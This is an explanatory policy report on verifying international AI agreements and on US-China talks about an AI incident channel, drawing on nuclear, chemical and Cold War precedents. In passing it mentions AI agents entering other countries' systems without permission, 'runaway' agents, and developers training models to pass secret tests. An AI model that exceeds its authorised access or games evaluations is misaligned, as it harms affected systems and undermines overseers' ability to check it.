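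The experts who made this forecast acknowledge that it assumes political will, and several of them work on verification and would like governments to fund it. UN advisers found that experts disagreed about whether verification hardware would work between rival states. Some estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible. The 2026 tests make the most pessimistic estimates less plausible, at least for distinguishing training from other work.

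### How verifiable is each threat?

Most of this research concerns large training runs, but a state might want to check other things too. The table marks conclusions based on tests or past cases as evidence (E) and the rest as judgement (J).

| What a state wants to verify | What it can check now | What more development might add |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip counts and power can rule some runs out at declared sites (J); methods that recognise training work on one chip and in simulations (E) | Reliable checks at declared data centres within about five years (J) |
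| Safeguards on a deployed model | Testers can find weaknesses, as the British and American institutes have done (E) | Proof that customers get the same model and safeguards that the testers examined (J) |
| Incident reporting | A victim may discover the incident independently, as Hugging Face did (E); nobody can be sure that a silent company has nothing to report (J) | Records that a developer cannot secretly alter (J) |
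| Biological misuse | Test orders can show whether a DNA supplier screens (J); the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to look for a secret laboratory (E) | Better warning from combined reports, but little certainty about intentions (J) |
| Small-scale use of open-weight models | Almost nothing before an attack, since users run them on their own computers (J) | Very little without watching ordinary computers (J) |

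A government can share incident reports with other states only if it learns of the incidents itself. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House accord does not require it either. Comparing reports from victims and developers would be a useful check, but only for incidents that somebody notices.

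The last row is the least promising. *How to Catch a GPU* deals only with specialised AI chips and leaves consumer chips to further research. A treaty can cover the publication of a model, which everyone can see, but once the model is out, the next practical check is on a later step, such as an order for DNA.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how demanding verification becomes when the parties tolerate very little risk. They believe superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they want to prevent anyone from building it until it can be done safely, perhaps for decades. Their agreement has these main parts:

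- **Thresholds.** Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are forbidden. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- **Coalition.** The United States and China lead the agreement and form its first executive council. They encourage other states to join with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and can use sanctions against those that refuse.
- **Chips.** Coalition members find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.
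- **Inspection.** Inspectors at first have continuous physical access to the chips, until better technical checks are ready.
- **Research.** States forbid research that would make general AI models more capable or undermine verification. They check this through interviews, whistle-blowers and intelligence.
- **Enforcement.** Responses to a violation begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting the project.

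The 90-day run in the example would use about 300 times as much compute as the upper threshold, passing it in roughly seven hours. DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was also above it. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones at that scale.

The limit of 16 chips fits the upper threshold well. If an H100 can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% of that rate, 16 would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the limit works only if algorithms don't improve. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, in less than three years a 90-day run on 16 chips could train a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as computing. They say they dislike doing so, but fear that otherwise even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

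Research is also the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues suggest that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes interviews and whistle-blowing more practical than they sound. But ideas cannot be detected through power use or customs checks, so a state would have much weaker evidence of a rival's secret research than of its secret training.

Whether the burden is worthwhile depends on the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who worries mainly about intrusions like those of 2026, could reasonably prefer a much higher threshold, which needs fewer inspections and can tolerate some missing chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and reaching the full agreement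 in stages.

### What did nuclear and chemical inspectors achieve?

A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, is a close parallel to a computing threshold. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, partly because the two sides disagreed about how accurately distant instruments could measure an explosion. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own test site. They then agreed on stronger checks, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Amodo cites the 1988 measurements as a model for AI. They suggest that rivals can develop measuring methods together, and that this can make an agreement possible.

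Harack and colleagues point out that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 also relied on new methods. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases. Verification removed a whole class of weapons for decades, but it did not prevent the treaty's collapse. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a forbidden missile.

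The IAEA's record shows both the value of partial verification and its main weakness. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq was secretly working on a bomb elsewhere. The world learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Member states then gave the agency stronger tools, including the right to visit more places and take environmental samples in countries that agree to it. In North Korea, samples taken in 1992 indicated that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted, but detecting this did not stop it from testing a bomb in 2006.

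Chemical inspectors have had similar results on a larger scale. By July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes, which left the country or were destroyed under international supervision. Yet a joint UN and OPCW investigation found the Syrian government responsible for an April 2017 attack with sarin, a nerve agent.

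Both inspectorates were therefore much better at checking declarations than at finding what a state had left out. AI verification has the same weakness, and the research on data centres concentrates on checking declarations, which is easier. But verification can be valuable even when it is incomplete, as both precedents show. Syria could no longer use the weapons it had given up, and North Korea's neighbours knew in 1992 that something was wrong.

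Inspections also burden the host country, which may need other benefits to accept them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and the OPCW helps with peaceful uses of chemistry. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to safe AI applications, which might interest countries without a frontier laboratory to inspect.

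### Secrets, hidden sites and delay

Companies and armies might refuse to let a rival examine their computers because doing so could expose secrets. Even the location or size of a data centre can be sensitive. The usual reply is that a verifier needs only the answer, not the data behind it. Lawfare explains that one side can run an agreed program on its private data, show the other side only the result, and prove that the program, the data and the result are genuine.

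Recent Nvidia chips already offer a form of this, called confidential computing, but the UN's advisers warn that it is unlikely to withstand every attack by a powerful state. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. One side would send in its encrypted data, the other would send in its secret tests, and only the results would come out. Keeping the tests secret would also prevent a developer from training a model to pass them.

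The neutral centre would have to be extremely secure, since it would hold some of the most valuable data in the world. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya's account of a workshop of about 40 specialists in California, says that great powers' hacking ability is easy to underestimate and that verification equipment must not give them another way in. No one has yet shown that a neutral centre could meet that standard. For the most secret military work, states may have to accept cruder evidence, such as power readings, or exclude the work from the agreement.

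Hidden facilities are a more serious objection, given what happened in Iraq. Scher and colleagues would search for them by combining supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence, whistle-blowers and short-notice inspections. A site of 100,000 chips would be hard to hide from all of these. A site of 1,000 chips would be much easier to miss, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. It could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. A lower threshold therefore makes small hidden sites more important, and so will better algorithms.

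Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new chips, although this would be simpler and new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They say the danger depends on the number of chips outside the system, whatever their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would satisfy either great power, since each would assume the other was withholding some chips.

Finally, verification may come too late. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given ability would fall more than 200-fold in five years. Supporters reply that states can begin with what already works. The UN's advisers describe a scheme that would need no new hardware and that they consider technically feasible. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company that owns the data centre would check for this notice before providing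 the chips. The scheme would work better for developers who rent their computing than for those who own it, and it would rely on each government to supervise its own companies.

The other reply is to prepare before there is an agreement to verify. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop verification tools, shared hardware for testing them, and a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. It also wants American intelligence agencies to improve their monitoring of foreign computing without relying on anyone's cooperation. Most of these steps would be useful even without a treaty, because better security against tampering also helps protect models from theft.

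The workshop in California found almost no researchers in mainland China working on how to verify AI treaties. The paper by Shih and colleagues suggests that this has begun to change. China would be unlikely to accept measuring devices designed only by Americans, and the United States would have the same doubts about Chinese ones, so joint development may matter as much as the quality of any single method.

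## Can the United States and China agree while they compete?

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, but have so far agreed only on promises that neither side can check. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about creating an emergency channel, and the two leaders authorised talks between their governments.

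The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to American export controls on chips. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi did agree that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's mid-2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached.

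The Geneva talks ended when Donald Trump took office. Asia Society mainly blames their staffing, saying that diplomats and White House generalists ran them and that nobody involved had both technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. A simpler explanation is that the new administration did not want them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue and found little interest.

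In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability alarmed American and Chinese officials, and they quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The US government had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society wrote its briefing.

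Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip controls out of the talks, although China has long wanted to revisit those controls. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

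On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said that cooperation might not solve every problem but that none could be solved without it, as World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* reports. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

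The two governments have described these meetings differently. The table uses the official statements quoted in Stanciuc, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Proposed mutual alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security | Listed AI among the subjects and did not mention the proposal |
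| Washington, late September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | People should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and AI should not take major military action autonomously | The two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

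The September texts differ mainly in Trump's preferred name for AI, which should be harmless if both sides mean the same technology. The difference over Shenzhen matters more. A limit on autonomous military action would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. But the American account of such a limit comes from a television interview with Bessent, and Xinhua reported only a general appeal by Xi. Other governments would be unwise to rely on a commitment that China has not repeated. Neither statement reports progress on the incident channel.

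### What would the channel carry?

The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

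A low threshold would produce more alerts, which would give officials practice and make each message less alarming. It would also force companies and governments to admit more embarrassing mistakes. With a high threshold, officials might use the channel for the first time during a crisis.

The channel also has to handle both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, which Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes. Either government could use it to report an accident or an attack by criminals on its territory, but neither is likely to report an attack by its own spies.

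Triolo points out that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The United States has no federal law requiring this, so if OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese website in June instead of an Australian one, the US government could probably have warned China through the channel only if OpenAI had chosen to report the incident.

Someone also has to receive the alert, understand it and act on it. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

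Staffing is difficult because, as Asia Society argues, expertise and authority sit in different parts of government in both countries. CAISI knows most about testing models but cannot stop a release. The Treasury has led the talks with China, but Bessent's staff is small and his department does not usually have a major role in AI policy. In China, responsibility is divided among internet regulators, industry and science ministries, diplomats, security services and the army, and no agency has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. An American official with a warning about a runaway AI agent might therefore reach a Chinese diplomat who could neither assess the warning nor order a company to respond.

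The channel only partly meets the test for international governance. It has two parties and creates a vague expectation that each will warn the other. But if one side fails to give a warning, the other can find out only by discovering the incident on its own.

### How did the Cold War channels work?

Reports often compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the leaders took hours to send, decode and translate, and the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American planes heading towards it were only going to investigate. Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military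 action if Israel did not stop its advance.

Johnson's message is a good model for an AI alert. It explained an ambiguous event before the Soviet Union could misread it, and the Soviets could compare the explanation with what the planes did next. An AI agent's behaviour may be harder to interpret, so an alert would be more convincing if it included details the victim could check, such as which systems the agent entered, when, and how to recognise its traffic.

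The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by regulating the behaviour that caused incidents. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other, sometimes colliding, and aircraft had been flying low over ships. The agreement banned simulated attacks and required crews to keep clear of each other, use signals, and give advance warning of dangerous manoeuvres. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. The two sides never agreed on a minimum distance between ships, and they left out submerged submarines, which were among their most secret vessels. Serious incidents became much less common afterwards, though better political relations may have contributed.

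An AI version of the naval agreement could set rules for tests, require agents to identify themselves, and have specialists meet every year to examine the records of past intrusions. It would not have to cover military projects. But each navy commanded its own ships, whereas private companies own most frontier AI agents. A captain could also see which country's ship was approaching, which may be harder to tell with an AI agent.

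China's record suggests that a crisis channel may fail when the danger is greatest, because a government can close it in protest. China suspended several military contacts in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

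Routine messages between specialists may be more durable. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, but said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. This is a good argument for reporting even minor intrusions through the AI channel, so that using it becomes normal.

### Relative gains and mutual suspicion

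Each government may care about how it does compared with its rival as well as about its own safety, a concern that political scientists call relative gains. The two-state model ignored this concern, but a small change can include it. Suppose that each state counts a fraction k of the other's losses as a gain to itself. If its rival takes a precaution, a state will take it too only when the cost satisfies

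c < pL − kqL.

The last term represents each state's incentive to leave its rival exposed. With the earlier numbers, the limit is 20 − 50k. If k is 0, each state takes a precaution costing 15 as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If k is more than 0.1, each skips the precaution even when certain that the other will take it, so the assurance problem has become an enforcement problem. Once k reaches 0.4, neither state takes any precaution that costs money, although as long as k is below 1, both would still be better off if both did.

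Even a mild rivalry can therefore ruin an agreement that would otherwise need only trust. But k should be much smaller for some dangers than for others. An epidemic in the United States would probably reach China, and a Chinese AI agent that damaged American hospitals might provoke retaliation, so China has little to gain from either. For anything that affects which country has the best AI, k is likely to be larger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

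Chip controls are the clearest example of this competition. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures, but China's official account of the leaders' meeting did not mention chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. So the two governments can apparently discuss AI incidents while disputing chip controls, which they did not manage to do in Geneva.

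An agreement that limited compute would be much harder to separate from American export controls. Inspectors would have to count China's chips, and the count would also show how well the controls were working and might reveal smuggled chips. China would be giving the United States useful information for the next round of controls.

American accusations that Chinese companies copy American models also make agreement harder. A White House memo of April 2026 did not say that the Chinese government had approved the copying, but officials who believe the accusations will be reluctant to share anything that shows how American models work, including some ways of testing them.

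Each side also suspects that the other's safety proposals are a trick. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally treat an American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race. Americans worry that China will win better terms by pleading that it is behind, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. These suspicions would matter less if the first commitments applied equally to both countries and gave neither an advantage in building better models.

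### What could rivals share safely?

The United States and China both face threats from criminals, terrorists and accidents, and China's AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among the dangers. Rivals have helped each other with such problems before. In the early 1960s the United States showed the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets, and both countries were safer if neither had an unauthorised explosion.

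Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) use this example in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a study of which safety research rivals could share. They assess four kinds of research for four dangers: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | More capable AI | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
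|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if they confirm only what both sides know | Possible, especially about hardware and site security | A partner could hide a way to fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | Little directly, but a state may push standards that favour its companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Limited, because partners may see how others use it | Depends on the equipment | Misuse of computing power, or sabotage |
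| Model evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible if testers share ways to get the best from a model | Likely in cyber security | Possible if partners get access to each other's models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, though they do not reject the other two. Their conclusion is expert judgement, and they do not try to measure the benefits of cooperating, so a low-risk project could also be of little use. The incident channel needs one of their protocols, a common definition of an AI incident with rules on what information to share and with whom. The researchers argue that partners can write such rules from knowledge they already have in common.

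The exchange on testing models that Bessent described may be harder, because a tester who shares a better method may help a rival build a better model. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a simple way to improve a model's answers, and some developers later built it into their products. The two governments could reduce this risk by starting with general advice on how to run a reliable test and leaving out their best methods.

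The two governments could also focus on nuclear and biological risks. Asia Society thinks these may be easier to discuss than cyber attacks, because neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire nuclear or biological weapons, while both use hacking against each other. American government laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024 and helped develop filters that detect dangerous questions. Anthropic is sharing the method with other developers through an industry group. A filter might be a modern counterpart to the permissive action link, since it could make Chinese models safer without making them more capable. But it could also reveal which questions American weapons experts consider dangerous, so they would have to decide whether a version without those details was still useful.

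### Which promises could hold now?

The following classification is a judgement about incentives, and better evidence about what each government wants could change it.

| Commitment | Main problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report an accident that the victim will probably discover | Assurance | Silence could look like an attack, but the sender needs confidence that the other side won't exploit the admission |
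| Report an accident that the victim will probably miss | Enforcement | Silence avoids embarrassment and keeps an AI system's abilities secret |
| Screen DNA orders | Mostly neither | Each country protects itself by screening, so the larger difficulty is supervising suppliers |
| Keep people in control of nuclear weapons | Mostly assurance | Neither wants a machine to start a war, but each may fear that the other will respond faster |
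| Contain AI agents during tests | Neither if the precautions are cheap, assurance if they slow developers down | Each suffers from its own accidents but may worry about losing time |
| Stop releasing the best hacking models openly | Enforcement | Open release brings Chinese companies customers and influence |
| Slow down frontier AI | Assurance or enforcement | The first if each mainly fears falling behind, the second if each hopes to win |

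The two governments could act now on most of the promises that need only assurance or are already in each country's interest. They could define an incident, appoint technical staff on both sides, test the channel with a practice alert, and meet every year to discuss the messages sent over it. They could also start joint research on verification, which would take years to produce results but would be useful if they later wanted a stronger agreement.

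A promise that is hard to enforce needs a penalty for breaking it or a reward for keeping it. China might delay the release of its best hacking models in exchange for access to chips, but the United States has kept chips out of the talks. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Such a bargain therefore looks unlikely for now. A joint slowdown also looks unlikely, even if both countries would prefer one, because neither could yet verify that the other had slowed down.

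Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one or two years and produce several narrow arrangements instead of a single treaty. Without waiting for these arrangements, the United States could make the incident channel more useful by requiring its developers to report serious incidents to the government within a few days.
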